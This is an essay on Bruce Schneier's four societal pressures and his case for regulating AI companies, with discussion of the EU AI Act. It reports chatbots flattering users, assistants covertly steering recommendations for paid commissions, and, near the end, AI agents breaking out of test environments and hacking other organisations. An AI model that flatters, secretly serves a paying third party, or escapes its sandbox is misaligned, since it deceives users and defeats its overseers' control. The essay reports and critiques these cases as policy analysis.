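# Bruce Schneier's four societal pressures and his case for regulating AI companies

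## How four pressures keep most people cooperating

The American security technologist Bruce Schneier uses four societal pressures to explain why strangers mostly behave well towards one another. Each helps hold people to the rules of their group: their own morals, their reputation, institutions such as the law, and security systems such as locks. Schneier set out the scheme in *Liars and Outliers* (2012; second edition October 2025), a book for general readers. In 2023 he used it to argue that governments should regulate the companies behind AI services.

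Schneier began as a cryptographer and widened his interests to computer networks, then to the economics and psychology of security. In the online conversation *Bruce Schneier* (Newcomb, Lebkowsky and Schneier, 2012), he recalled that he had meant to write mostly about the 2008 financial crisis. He realized his real subject was trust only when a couple of early readers happened to tell him so on the same day.

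Schneier means a fairly impersonal kind of trust. In the opening chapter, he lets a stranger into his house to unclog a drain without checking the man's identity. The man does the job, takes off his shoes to spare the floors, and accepts a cheque without checking it. Neither knows anything about the other's character. Trusting a friend is different, and the difference becomes important when Schneier turns to AI. With the stranger, he was relying on his insurance company's recommendation, the courts, and ordinary manners. One reader of his blog objected that this was only misplaced optimism. Schneier (2012), in *More "Liars and Outliers" Links*, replied that he had flown home from London the day before, relying on airlines, air traffic controllers and a taxi driver, and that such reliance works out millions of times a day, which is what the book sets out to explain.

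### The dilemma

The starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Police hold two burglars in separate rooms and offer each the same deal for testifying against the other. With prison terms picked for illustration, the years each man serves look like this:

| | B stays silent | B testifies |
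|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 1, B 1 | A 10, B 0 |
| **A testifies** | A 0, B 10 | A 6, B 6 |

If B stays silent, testifying cuts A's sentence from one year to none. If B testifies, doing the same cuts A's sentence from ten years to six. So A does better by testifying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up serving six years, when they would each have served one if both had stayed silent. In *Societal Pressures*, the book's sixth chapter, Schneier writes that such dilemmas have no solution. A game theorist would say they have exactly one solution, which is bad for both players, but Schneier is still right that two self-interested players who meet once can't reach the better outcome unless something outside the game changes the payoffs.

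Schneier calls the general case a societal dilemma, in which a member of a group must choose between what the group wants and a competing interest. Members cooperate when they follow the group's norm and defect when they break it, whether for good or bad reasons. Each fisherman gains by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if they all do. Each taxpayer gains by not paying while others pay to maintain the roads. Two participants in the online conversation thought he was conflating different problems. Jef Poskanzer pointed out that in an overused commons people see others grabbing and rush to get their share before it runs out, which the two burglars cannot do. Schneier answered that such differences matter more to game theorists than to him, but he agreed that people respond to what others do, and are more likely to pay tax when they think everyone else is paying.

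The competing interest can be greed, but a man may also steal because he is starving, because his gang expects it of him, or because he thinks the law is wicked. In Chapter 11, Schneier adds the person who believes others are already cheating at his expense and can't stand to look like a sucker. "Society" can mean a family, a bus full of passengers or the whole planet, so a mafioso who talks to the police is cooperating with the wider society while defecting from the Mafia.

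Schneier gives the example of a shopper buying a television, who could in theory work out that counterfeit money is the better choice whether the box holds a television or rocks. Hardly anyone reasons this way at the checkout. Shoppers just pay with real money, and Schneier uses the four pressures to explain why.

### Four reasons not to steal

Most people refrain from stealing because they believe it is wrong or know they would feel guilty afterwards. They apply this moral pressure to themselves, so it makes theft less rewarding even when nobody else is involved. Nobody has to stand guard when they make the choice, though someone had to teach them right from wrong beforehand. Moral pressure fails with people who feel no guilt and with people whose conscience tells them to break the rule.

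An office honesty box for coffee money relies on conscience alone. In a later part of the same conversation, Lebkowsky, Poskanzer and Schneier's *Bruce Schneier* (2012), Schneier described an experiment in which researchers put a photograph of eyes behind such a box, with a photograph of flowers as the control. The eyes raised payments significantly, though later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind have had mixed results. It also isn't obvious which pressure the eyes would be applying. Schneier calls the photograph a security mechanism, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from taking coffee without paying. If it works, it does so by making people feel watched, which is closer to reputation.

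Reputational pressure comes from how others respond to what someone does. Schneier says that if a friend stole his sweater, he wouldn't call the police, but he would stop inviting the friend over. The friend therefore has to weigh the sweater against the friendship. In his first chapter, Schneier describes reputational pressure as much stronger than moral pressure. This is slightly at odds with his account of theft, in which conscience restrains most people and reputation restrains only some of the rest. Perhaps he means that disgrace affects people more strongly than guilt does, even though guilt restrains more of them.

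Reputation works by responding to what people have already done. According to *Reputational Pressures*, the eighth chapter, people are worse than they suppose at telling liars from truth-tellers, but good at noticing when someone has cheated them and at punishing it. For reputation to deter a thief, then, the victim needs to know who the thief is and be able to tell people whose opinion the thief cares about. A stranger passing through town has little to lose. Reputation also doesn't help if the thief's friends admire the theft. *The Tribal Mind*, an essay that compares Schneier with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, notes that loyalty to a criminal gang is cooperation within the gang but defection to everyone else.

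Institutional pressure comes from codified rules and laws, backed by sanctions or, occasionally, rewards. Citizens mostly delegate it by electing legislators, who hand enforcement to an agency or a police force. A thief must then also weigh a fine or a prison term, discounted by the chance of getting away with it. Police and courts are expensive, and honest people have to do the paperwork too. Schneier concedes in chapter 14 that those in power also prescribe many of the pressures. Through most of history, those in power were autocrats. Penalties can also be too small to matter. In *Liars & Outliers*, a review for a list of recommended books on cybersecurity, Ben Smith asks why some companies treat fines as a cost of doing business.

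Schneier says door locks and burglar alarms deter the would-be thieves whom the other pressures don't stop. He defines a security system as any mechanism that prevents, interrupts, traces or softens defection, which includes fences, guards, audits, forensic work and whatever helps a victim recover. He treats security as a separate pressure for two reasons. It is the only one that can physically constrain people, however untrustworthy they are, and the only one that individuals can put in place by themselves. A householder can fit a lock, but can't pass a law or give someone a bad reputation alone. Security systems also have drawbacks. They cost money, inconvenience people who were never going to steal, and can be defeated by criminals with a locksmith's skills. Jon Lebkowsky, interviewing Schneier, suggested that locks therefore divide thieves into those who give up and those who look for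 a way round. Schneier called this a useful oversimplification.

### Adding the pressures up

A little arithmetic makes the scheme easier to handle. The inequality and the numbers here are an invented illustration, not Schneier's. Say that a person defects when

gain > guilt + reputational loss + (chance of being caught × penalty) + cost of beating security

and that the gain is a laptop worth $400 to whoever takes it, fastened to a table by a cable lock.

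| | In the office, among colleagues | In a busy station, among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | $150 | $150 |
| Reputational loss | $200 | $0 |
| Chance of being caught × penalty | 10% × $1,000 = $100 | 2% × $1,000 = $20 |
| Cost of beating the lock | $50 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$500** | **$220** |

In the office, stealing the laptop costs $100 more than it brings in, so the person leaves it alone. In the station, the same person, with the same conscience and under the same law, would come out $180 ahead, because anonymity removes the reputational loss and most of the risk of arrest. To close that gap by punishment alone, a legislature would have to raise the penalty tenfold, to $10,000. Alternatively, the police could catch one thief in five, or the owner could buy a lock that costs $230 to defeat. All of these measures cost more than the reputational pressure from colleagues, which was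 free. A colleague who feels no guilt would face a total cost of only $350 in the office and would steal the laptop there.

The calculation explains one of the book's ten design principles, that financial penalties should account for the likelihood of detection. *Liars and Outliers Review*, a reader's review, lists all ten, which appear near the end of the book. The calculation shouldn't be used for much more than that, because it assumes someone with a conscience and a reputation to lose, which is a safer assumption for office workers than for companies or AI agents. It also makes anonymity look better understood than it is. When Lebkowsky asked why people who behave well in person behave badly online, Schneier said "We don't know" and offered several theories, including anonymity, the lack of social cues, and groups that reward extreme behaviour.

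### Why larger societies lean on law and locks

The station is a fair picture of what happens to a society as it grows. Smith cites Dunbar's number, an estimate from primatology that a person can maintain about 150 relationships. In a village of that size, cooperation depends almost entirely on conscience and gossip. If one person in a hundred cheats, the village has one or two cheats, whom everyone knows, while a city of a million has ten thousand. Schneier argues in *Technological Advances*, chapter 16, that growth does harm even when the percentage of defectors stays the same, because there are more of them to organise and their behaviour starts to look normal, which draws in others. People in a larger society also have more dealings, over longer distances, with people they will never meet again. Society therefore has to add institutions and security systems to morals and reputation, and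 he thinks the mixture is more expensive and less effective.

There is at least one awkward case. *Book Review* (2012) presents Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, as a place where moral and reputational pressure keep order among millions of users. Stack Exchange displays a reputation score for each user, so strangers can see each other's records. But it also automatically delays posts from users who post too often, which is a security system in Schneier's sense. The example seems to show that engineering can make reputation work in groups much larger than a village. Schneier accepts this, since another of his ten principles is to use security systems to scale up the older pressures.

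Schneier wants to limit the scope of defection, which includes how many people defect, how often, and how much damage they do. *How Societal Pressures Fail*, chapter 15, reports that Americans paid $345 billion less tax than they owed in 2001, about 19 percent of the total due, and that by one estimate a quarter of individuals admit to cheating. But one corporation avoiding billions costs other taxpayers far more than thousands of waiters hiding their tips. Technology can increase the damage each defector does. Schneier says a fishery can survive a few men who overfish with ordinary gear, until one of them has driftnets and can wreck the stock single-handed. A rate of defection that was tolerable for centuries may then become intolerable, even though people are no less honest than before.

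Technology also opens what he calls the security gap, the time between attackers learning to exploit a technology and defenders restoring the balance. Schneier (2012), in *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, uses the car as an example. A bank robber could simply use a getaway car, while the police had to agree that they needed a car, find the budget, choose a model, write policies and train officers. Defenders also have to cover every line of attack, while an attacker needs only one hole. Some inventions help defenders more. Schneier lists fingerprinting, which helped detectives and did nothing for burglars, and radio, which did more for patrolmen than for criminals.

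Schneier argues that the gap grows when technology changes quickly, and grows more when social habits change with it. That is plausible, but he argues it from cases and doesn't measure it. His essay *Our New Regimes of Trust* describes a race between bad guys and good guys. A commenter named Eric improved on this, writing that the lag is really between clever individuals and slow, large organisations. He counted Chinese dissidents who got past the early state firewalls among the quick individuals.

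### Why the aim is not zero

Eric's dissidents raise the question of whether a society should want to win every such race, and Schneier thinks it should not. One reason is that security has diminishing returns. Too much of it also "lands you in a police state", a warning of his quoted in a review by the Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy blog. Game theory gives another reason. In the Hawk-Dove game, players either fight, as hawks, or yield, as doves, and a hawk does best among doves. So, as another review, *Liars & Outliers*, points out, each defector that society removes leaves more for the remaining ones to gain, which makes the last few the hardest to get rid of.

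His other reason is that some defectors are right. The four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 were breaking the rules, and so were the people who helped slaves escape to Canada. The same review mentions the Skunk Works, the Lockheed design group of the 1940s, which could not have existed if executives had been able to make every engineer fill in every form. A society that stamps out defection also loses its reformers, and Schneier expects it to stagnate. He has the same concern about surveillance. Cameras in every public space might stop some drivers from rolling through stop signs, but they might also discourage original thinking.

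Schneier wants more societal pressure, because single defectors can do more harm, but also less, because reform depends on people who break rules. He acknowledges this tension and calls it the big challenge of the coming decade. The book doesn't resolve it, and hardly could, because it defines cooperation and defection relative to whatever norm a group has. By that definition, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, were cooperators until the Wall came down. Schneier deliberately leaves aside which norms deserve obedience, and without an answer to that, nobody can say how much defection is right, beyond that there should be some.

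### What reviewers doubted

Schneier himself raises the most interesting difficulty, which is that formal rules can weaken moral and reputational pressure, so that people defect more than they would have with no rule at all. *Liars and Outliers by Bruce Schneier (Review)* singles out this argument. Smith's example is a day-care centre that introduces a fee for late collection, which some parents embrace. The usual reading is that the fee turns a discourtesy into a service the parents have bought. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that coming late is worth $10 to a parent, and guilt towards the staff deters them as much as a $12 charge would. The parent comes on time. If the centre then charges $5 and guilt drops to $2 because the account is settled, the total deterrent is only $7, so the parent comes late. A legislator who assumes that a new rule simply adds to the existing pressures can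 therefore make things worse.

Schneier recommends considering all four pressures together, and his ten principles include fostering empathy and community as well as setting penalties. That is sensible, but a legislator can't use any of the principles to predict whether a fine will deter people or whether they will treat it as the price of breaking the rule.

Robert Schaefer called the book "pseudo-science" in a hostile review titled *Liars and Outliers*. His main complaint was that "defector" is a loaded word that closes the reader's mind. Schneier (2012), in *A Negative Liars and Outliers Review*, linked to the review and promised to put it on the book's page beside the praise, while his readers pointed out that the word is standard in game theory. The readers had the stronger argument, since the first chapter defines the term without moral content and applies it to people who hid Jews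 from the Nazis. Schaefer also objected that Schneier reduces choice to economic utility. This is partly fair, because although the example of the shopper with the television shows that Schneier knows people don't calculate, he mostly models them as if they do.

Friendlier readers supported Schaefer's third charge, that the conclusions are too general to act on. Matt Sarrel (2012), reviewing the book for Byte, found it stimulating for policy people but nearly empty of practical security advice. Rob Slade (2012), in *Liars and Outliers*, thought the models useful but complained that Schneier mentions many studies, examines few in depth, and leaves gaps in his list of security controls. The crime scientist Paul Ekblom (2012), in *Liars and Outliers*, was far warmer. He thought the scheme gave his discipline the definition of crime it had lacked, and he liked the uniform tables in which the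 book lays out its cases. He picks out the case of doping in sport, where the four pressures are guilt at not winning fairly, the loss of fans and sponsors, bans, and drug tests. His only request, which he called a minor concern, was for a tighter treatment of some key concepts, including "pressures". The concern seems larger than he allowed, because "pressures" is the book's central term and a single device, such as the photograph of the eyes, can easily fall under two or three of the headings.

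Schneier told Lebkowsky that he had hoped the book would be a grand theory of security, but thought he had ended up with a framework that has some explanatory power. The reader whose review included the ten principles thought the book lacked a proposal for getting the government, which applies so much of the pressure on everyone else, to follow those principles itself.

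## Why people may trust AI as a friend when it is a company's service

In his Harvard Kennedy School talk *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) sorted the four pressures into two pairs. He used the pairs to argue that people will mistake AI services for friends and that the companies selling those services will take advantage of the mistake.

Each pair supports a different kind of trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in a known person's intentions, such as expecting a friend to do the right thing even in situations neither of you has thought about. Social trust is confidence that strangers and systems will behave reliably and predictably, regardless of anyone's motives. In Schneier's example, a friend might take a package across town because she is helpful and values the friendship. The post office takes it because delivering packages is a service with rules behind it, and only that arrangement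 can grow to the scale of FedEx.

The first chapter of the book already separated trust in people's intentions from trust in their actions. In 2023, Schneier linked this distinction to the four pressures, saying that morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. He said he hadn't appreciated in 2012 how different the two pairs are. Morals and reputation work through human connection, while laws and technology force people to act as if they were trustworthy.

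Schneier's main example doesn't quite fit his distinction between interpersonal and social trust. He doesn't know his Uber driver, but each can be confident that the other won't cheat or attack him, because the company watches the ride and they rate each other with stars. Schneier counts this as social trust, but a star rating is a reputation, collected from strangers and turned into a number. *Review of Liars and Outliers* describes online reviews as a security system that enforces reputational pressure. That seems right, and it puts Uber on both sides of Schneier's distinction. Conscience also supports both kinds of trust. By his account in 2012, most people refrain from stealing from strangers because they think stealing is wrong.

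The book's own, weaker claim still holds. Beyond the size of a village, somebody has to build and run a system, so it matters who runs it. Uber's ratings may give drivers and passengers good reason to trust each other, but no reason to trust Uber.

Schneier concedes that large systems embed prejudice and ignore context, though he also says that borrowers have more options now that algorithms decide on loans. In a comment on *AI and Trust*, the copy of the talk on his blog Schneier on Security, a reader called Matthias U replied that this is true only if the algorithm approves the loan, because a rejected borrower no longer has a banker to appeal to.

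### Sandwich sellers and large companies

Chapter 13 of *Liars and Outliers* gives reasons to doubt that reputation systems can keep companies honest, even if they work among strangers. It starts with a market for sandwiches. The Center for a Stateless Society, a market-anarchist group, took the book to suggest that they could, and its review predicts that mechanisms like eBay's will replace much of what the state now enforces.

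A sandwich costs $4 to make, and a merchant has to charge at least $5 to stay in business. At $6, customers buy 100 sandwiches between them. At $5 they buy 150, and whoever is cheapest gets all the trade. If there are just two merchants (the chapter leaves the number open), their earnings over the $4 cost look like this:

| | B charges $6 | B charges $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $6** | A $100, B $100 | A $0, B $150 |
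| **A charges $5** | A $150, B $0 | A $75, B $75 |

The merchants face the same dilemma as the burglars. Each does better by charging $5 whatever the other does, so both end up with $75 when they could have had $100. But here everyone else is pleased with the result. Merchants who fix prices cooperate with each other but defect from society, so society presses them to compete. The pressure comes from the belief that price-fixing is wrong, the sleazy reputation of price-fixers, antitrust laws and price-comparison websites.

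Schneier thinks morals and reputation are largely enough in a local market, provided that there are enough sellers and buyers know what they are buying. The second condition matters a lot. Suppose a merchant who sells sandwiches for $5 finds a filling that cuts her cost to $3 and doubles her margin. Schneier writes that she deserves the extra business if customers don't notice that the sandwiches are any worse. That is fine if the filling is as good, but customers also wouldn't notice if it were slowly poisoning them. Her competitors would then have to copy her or lose business. Economists call this a lemons market, in which bad products drive out good ones because sellers know much more than buyers.

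The pressures weaken further when the seller is a large corporation. Schneier asks the reader to imagine a boardroom discussing the Double Irish, a legal tax loophole that could save the company millions. Someone who objects that it is immoral won't persuade the others, especially if competitors already use it. He says the law is the closest thing corporations have to morals. He makes an exception for small firms, which can be an extension of the person who runs them.

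Reputational pressure has limits too. Buyers could in theory punish a brand of bottled water that contains toxins, but they would need to know which chemicals it contains and what doses are harmful, and the illness might take decades to appear. Sometimes the victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. This was true of the 140,000 people whose details the data broker ChoicePoint let criminals steal in 2005. Fines don't always make up for these limits. Merck Serono agreed in 2011 to pay $44.5 million for illegally marketing a drug over eight years, which was less than 2 percent of one year's sales.

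In 2023, Schneier summed this up by saying that corporations are precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them be. The book is more careful, noting for instance that big companies are cautious because they have more reputation to lose than individuals do. But it goes too far in saying that the law obliges a for-profit company to maximise shareholder value. When Lebkowsky and colleagues discussed the passage online, Ron Sipherd pointed out that boards have wide latitude in deciding what benefits the owners in the long run. Schneier confirmed a misprint in the passage but did not address the legal point. That point matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Competition may push them towards profit anyway, but the law doesn't require them to maximise it.

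### Companies as "slow AI"

Schneier connects corporations to AI partly by analogy. The science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig in 2017 that artificial intelligence was developed somewhere between 1553 and 1844, by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" (Tim B., *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*). Boing Boing (2017) summarised the idea as machines that people build to optimise for one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, had made a similar comparison that year in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He took Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields, and thought this AI did what every technology start-up wishes it could do.

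The analogy between companies and AI holds in at least one respect, since an organisation can pursue a goal that hardly anyone in it would choose. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose employees all know that people value friendships offline, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander accepts the analogy but rejects Chiang's use of it to dismiss the fear of AI as capitalists' fear of themselves. He compares this to arguing that fusion power plants can't exist because stars are the real fusion power plants. Schneier leaned towards Chiang's conclusion in 2023, when he called the well-known scenario of an AI destroying the Earth to make paperclips "a weird fear". He left that remark out of the revised version, *AI and Trust* (2025).

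The analogy between corporations and AI fails because corporations are made of people, who have consciences and can refuse an order or call a journalist. Corporations also can't think much faster than the people in them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes them as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense, because many people can divide up a task.

The political theorist David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) treats states as well as corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers and no conscience. This is awkward for Schneier because if companies are slow AI, then so are the governments he wants to put in charge of them. Schneier accepts this line of descent in his 2025 version and still thinks governments have to do the job. His argument doesn't need the analogy. It only requires the fact that profit-seeking companies control the AI systems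 most people talk to.

### A service that talks like a person

Schneier's argument about AI starts from people's tendency to assume that a thing is the same inside as it appears on the surface. This assumption works well enough with other people but less well with a company, whose friendly spokesperson is easily mistaken for the organisation. It is even less reliable with a chatbot, because the user sees only a conversation and not the underlying system, which a company has trained and given hidden instructions. Schneier thinks the gap between interface and implementation is much wider with AI than with anything before it. He expects people to fall into what he calls the friend/service confusion, giving a company or its AI the kind of trust that suits a friend.

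Schneier also insists that companies choose to make AI seem human when they could build something plainer, more like a search engine. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) adds that companies train chatbots to flatter users by giving the answer that will most satisfy them, even when another answer would be correct. He says they do this for market share and profit.

Some philosophers would say that Schneier has misnamed this mistake. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he wouldn't have betrayed them by oversleeping. By that standard, what Schneier calls social trust is only reliance, and nobody can properly trust a chatbot. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, made the related objection that people who never consider a risk aren't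 trusting anyone. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues nearly the opposite, that a climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold, even though the rope has no intentions. Nguyen's account seems more useful here, because a user who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers is vulnerable whether or not she thinks of it as a friend.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how far they credited a language model with various mental states, then let them revise their decisions in a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was intelligent took more of the advice, while those who credited it with feelings and experience took, if anything, less. This counts against the simplest version of Schneier's prediction, since the participants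 seem to have treated the model as a competent service. The result fits better with another danger on his list, "mistaken expertise", in which users overrate what an AI knows because it sounds confident. However, a short task is weak evidence of how people trust an assistant they have confided in for months.

The best evidence on longer use is a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The engaging voice did not produce the most emotional dependence, which suggests that a human manner is not enough to create attachment. At moderate levels of use, people assigned a voice were somewhat less dependent than people who typed, but this difference faded among heavy users. In every group, heavier users tended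 to be lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, though, so lonely people may have used it more.

Some users do become attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a companion, and the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is a small minority, even considering that only paying customers could choose it, but with hundreds of millions of users it still amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

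The evidence on flattery is more worrying. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Flattering answers made people more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. People also rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

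Competition can reward a company for flattering its customers so that they return, even if nobody there intends any harm. Users do object when the flattery becomes ridiculous, but they might not complain if it were subtler. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it was too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Who the assistant works for

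Schneier's main worry is the double agent, a service that appears to work for its user while also working for its owner. He points out that such services are already normal online. People use Amazon's search as if it served their interests, and it returns products whose sellers paid for placement. A chatbot could do the same less visibly. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't easily tell whether it chose that hotel because it suits her best or because the hotel paid the AI company a commission.

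The risk of losing customers may deter a company from doing this, but how much depends on the chance of getting caught, as it did for the laptop thief. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hotel pays the company $20 for each booking and that a customer is worth $400 in future profit. Steering her to the hotel is then profitable as long as the chance of losing her over it is below 5 percent. No sensible company would try it if half of all customers noticed and left, but a company that cared only about profit would do it every time if only one in a hundred did.

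In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice advertisements in a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ones higher. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they found it manipulative and less trustworthy. People do mind this sort of betrayal, but, as in the lemons market, they can't punish a company for it until somebody tells them it is happening.

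In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the answers recommend. In February, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. This is some evidence for the optimists, since at least one company thought that customers would reward loyalty. Labelled advertisements also don't make a chatbot a double agent in Schneier's sense, because nobody is hiding them. But they give the company a paying client other than the user, and an outsider can't confirm from a single answer that the client had no influence on it.

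Besides conversation, Schneier gives two other reasons for expecting AI to be worse than search engines and social media, which are intimacy and power. An assistant is more useful the more it knows, so people will want it with them all day, learning from everything they do. As for power, people sometimes have no choice but to entrust themselves to an institution, such as the local police, and he expects the same to happen with AI. In 2023 he had also argued that users who are fixated on the person they imagine they are talking to will forget how powerful the company behind the AI is.

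Agents that act for their users make this more concrete. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could read a user's email with permission and fill in forms on websites. That September, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from some online merchants without leaving the chat, and charged the merchants a fee. It said the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed, but that when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking would depend partly on whether they had enabled the new checkout. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, which may well be true. But the practice also helps OpenAI earn fees, so the ranking alone can't show which reason was behind it.

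Someone who tells an agent to book a hotel may never see the alternatives, so they have even less chance of noticing a bias than someone who reads a recommendation and can still look at other hotels. Switching to another assistant also gets harder as the current one accumulates years of a person's mail and habits. Schneier is working on a partial solution, a digital wallet that keeps all of a person's data in one place under their control and lets apps read it only with permission. This should make switching easier, but users would still need a way to find out that they should switch.

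## What Schneier wants governments to do, and how far the law does it

Schneier concludes that governments have to keep AI companies honest, because customers can't punish a betrayal they don't notice. He argues that markets won't supply social trust on their own, just as they didn't supply the health and safety codes that let people fly or eat in a restaurant without worrying. The comparison is fair because diners can't inspect the kitchen, so they may not notice a violation either.

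Schneier wants the rules to bind AI controllers, the people and organisations that build, train, deploy or direct AI systems. He thinks an AI has no agency and some human is always responsible for what it does, though he adds that this may change. A law that treated the AI as the wrongdoer would repeat the friend/service confusion by mistaking a company's product for a person.

Schneier's list of remedies has changed over the years. In the 2023 version of his talk on Schneier on Security, he called for transparency laws, safety laws, serious penalties, data fiduciaries and public AI models. In the 2025 version on the same site, he added minimum security standards and limits on how far double agents may spy on and manipulate their users, and argued at length for what he calls integrity. He dropped data fiduciaries without saying why. His November 2026 list is shorter and more radical, and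 includes making AI companies liable for the effects of their products and breaking up the tech monopolies.

### What disclosure would miss

Transparency laws would require a company to disclose when it uses AI, how it trained the system and what biases the system has. The EU has begun to require such disclosure. The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Among other things, companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

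That stops a company from presenting a chatbot as a human, but it does nothing about double agents. A full account of the training data wouldn't either. A useful transparency law would have to cover payments. EU consumer law already requires online search services to disclose paid rankings, though it is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result.

Schneier's proposed safety laws would govern when and how an AI may affect the world. He leaves them vague, but they could require an agent to get its user's approval before spending money, or a taxi company to get a permit before removing the driver.

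### How large a fine has to be

Schneier asks for penalties large enough to make trustworthy behaviour pay, and for some way of recognising when a company has broken the law. The two demands belong together, as the inequality used earlier for the stolen laptop shows. If conscience and reputation count for nothing, it shrinks to

fine > gain ÷ chance of being caught

In the earlier hypothetical, hotels pay an AI company $20 for each booking. Suppose such payments are illegal, the company steers 10 million bookings a year, and its turnover is $20 billion. It would gain $200 million a year from the payments.

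| Chance of being caught | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $2 billion | 10% |
| 20% | $1 billion | 5% |
| 50% | $400 million | 2% |

*Chapter XII* of the EU's AI Act caps fines for large companies at 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and 3 percent for most other breaches, or at €35 million and €15 million if those sums are higher. *Article 101* sets the same 3 percent limit for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For the imaginary company, 3 percent is $600 million, which deters it only if it expects to be caught more than one time in three. With a 7 percent cap, the threshold would be one time in seven. But the higher cap probably wouldn't apply, because the Act bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a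 slightly worse hotel room is hardly significant harm.

The fine deters less the longer the breach lasts, because the cap is based on a single year's turnover while the gains accumulate. After three years of steering, the company has made $600 million, and even if detection were certain, a 3 percent fine would only take that back. Regulators may consider profits from the breach when they set a fine, but they can't exceed the cap.

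Governments could raise the cap on fines or catch more offenders. In August 2026, the Commission gained powers that should help it catch them. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Such a restriction would hurt a company with many European customers far more than a fine of 3 percent of its annual turnover.

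### Whom the AI Act regulates

Schneier thinks the EU made a critical mistake by regulating AIs and not the humans behind them. The text of the EU's AI Act doesn't support this. Its section on *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties* places the duties on the provider, defined as the person, company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, must keep documentation, manage quality and correct faults.

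The law also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use these systems in their work, rather than on the software. Under *Article 26*, in the same Commission edition, deployers must put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

A better version of Schneier's complaint still holds, though. Lawmakers based the duties on what a system can do and what people use it for, so a company can do something dangerous with a system that the Act doesn't cover. This may have happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or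 January. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt whether it covers models that a company is still testing. A law that regulated how AI companies behave at every stage of a model's development would avoid that doubt.

Much of the Act doesn't apply yet either. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. New bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

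One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that these amendments mostly gave the EU more time. Whether or not she is right about overregulation, the delay is an example of the security gap, with legislators in the position of the police department that couldn't yet decide which car to buy.

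### Paying for harm

Liability lets an injured person sue the company without waiting for a regulator. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software, including AI. They apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that the directive also lightens their burden of proof.

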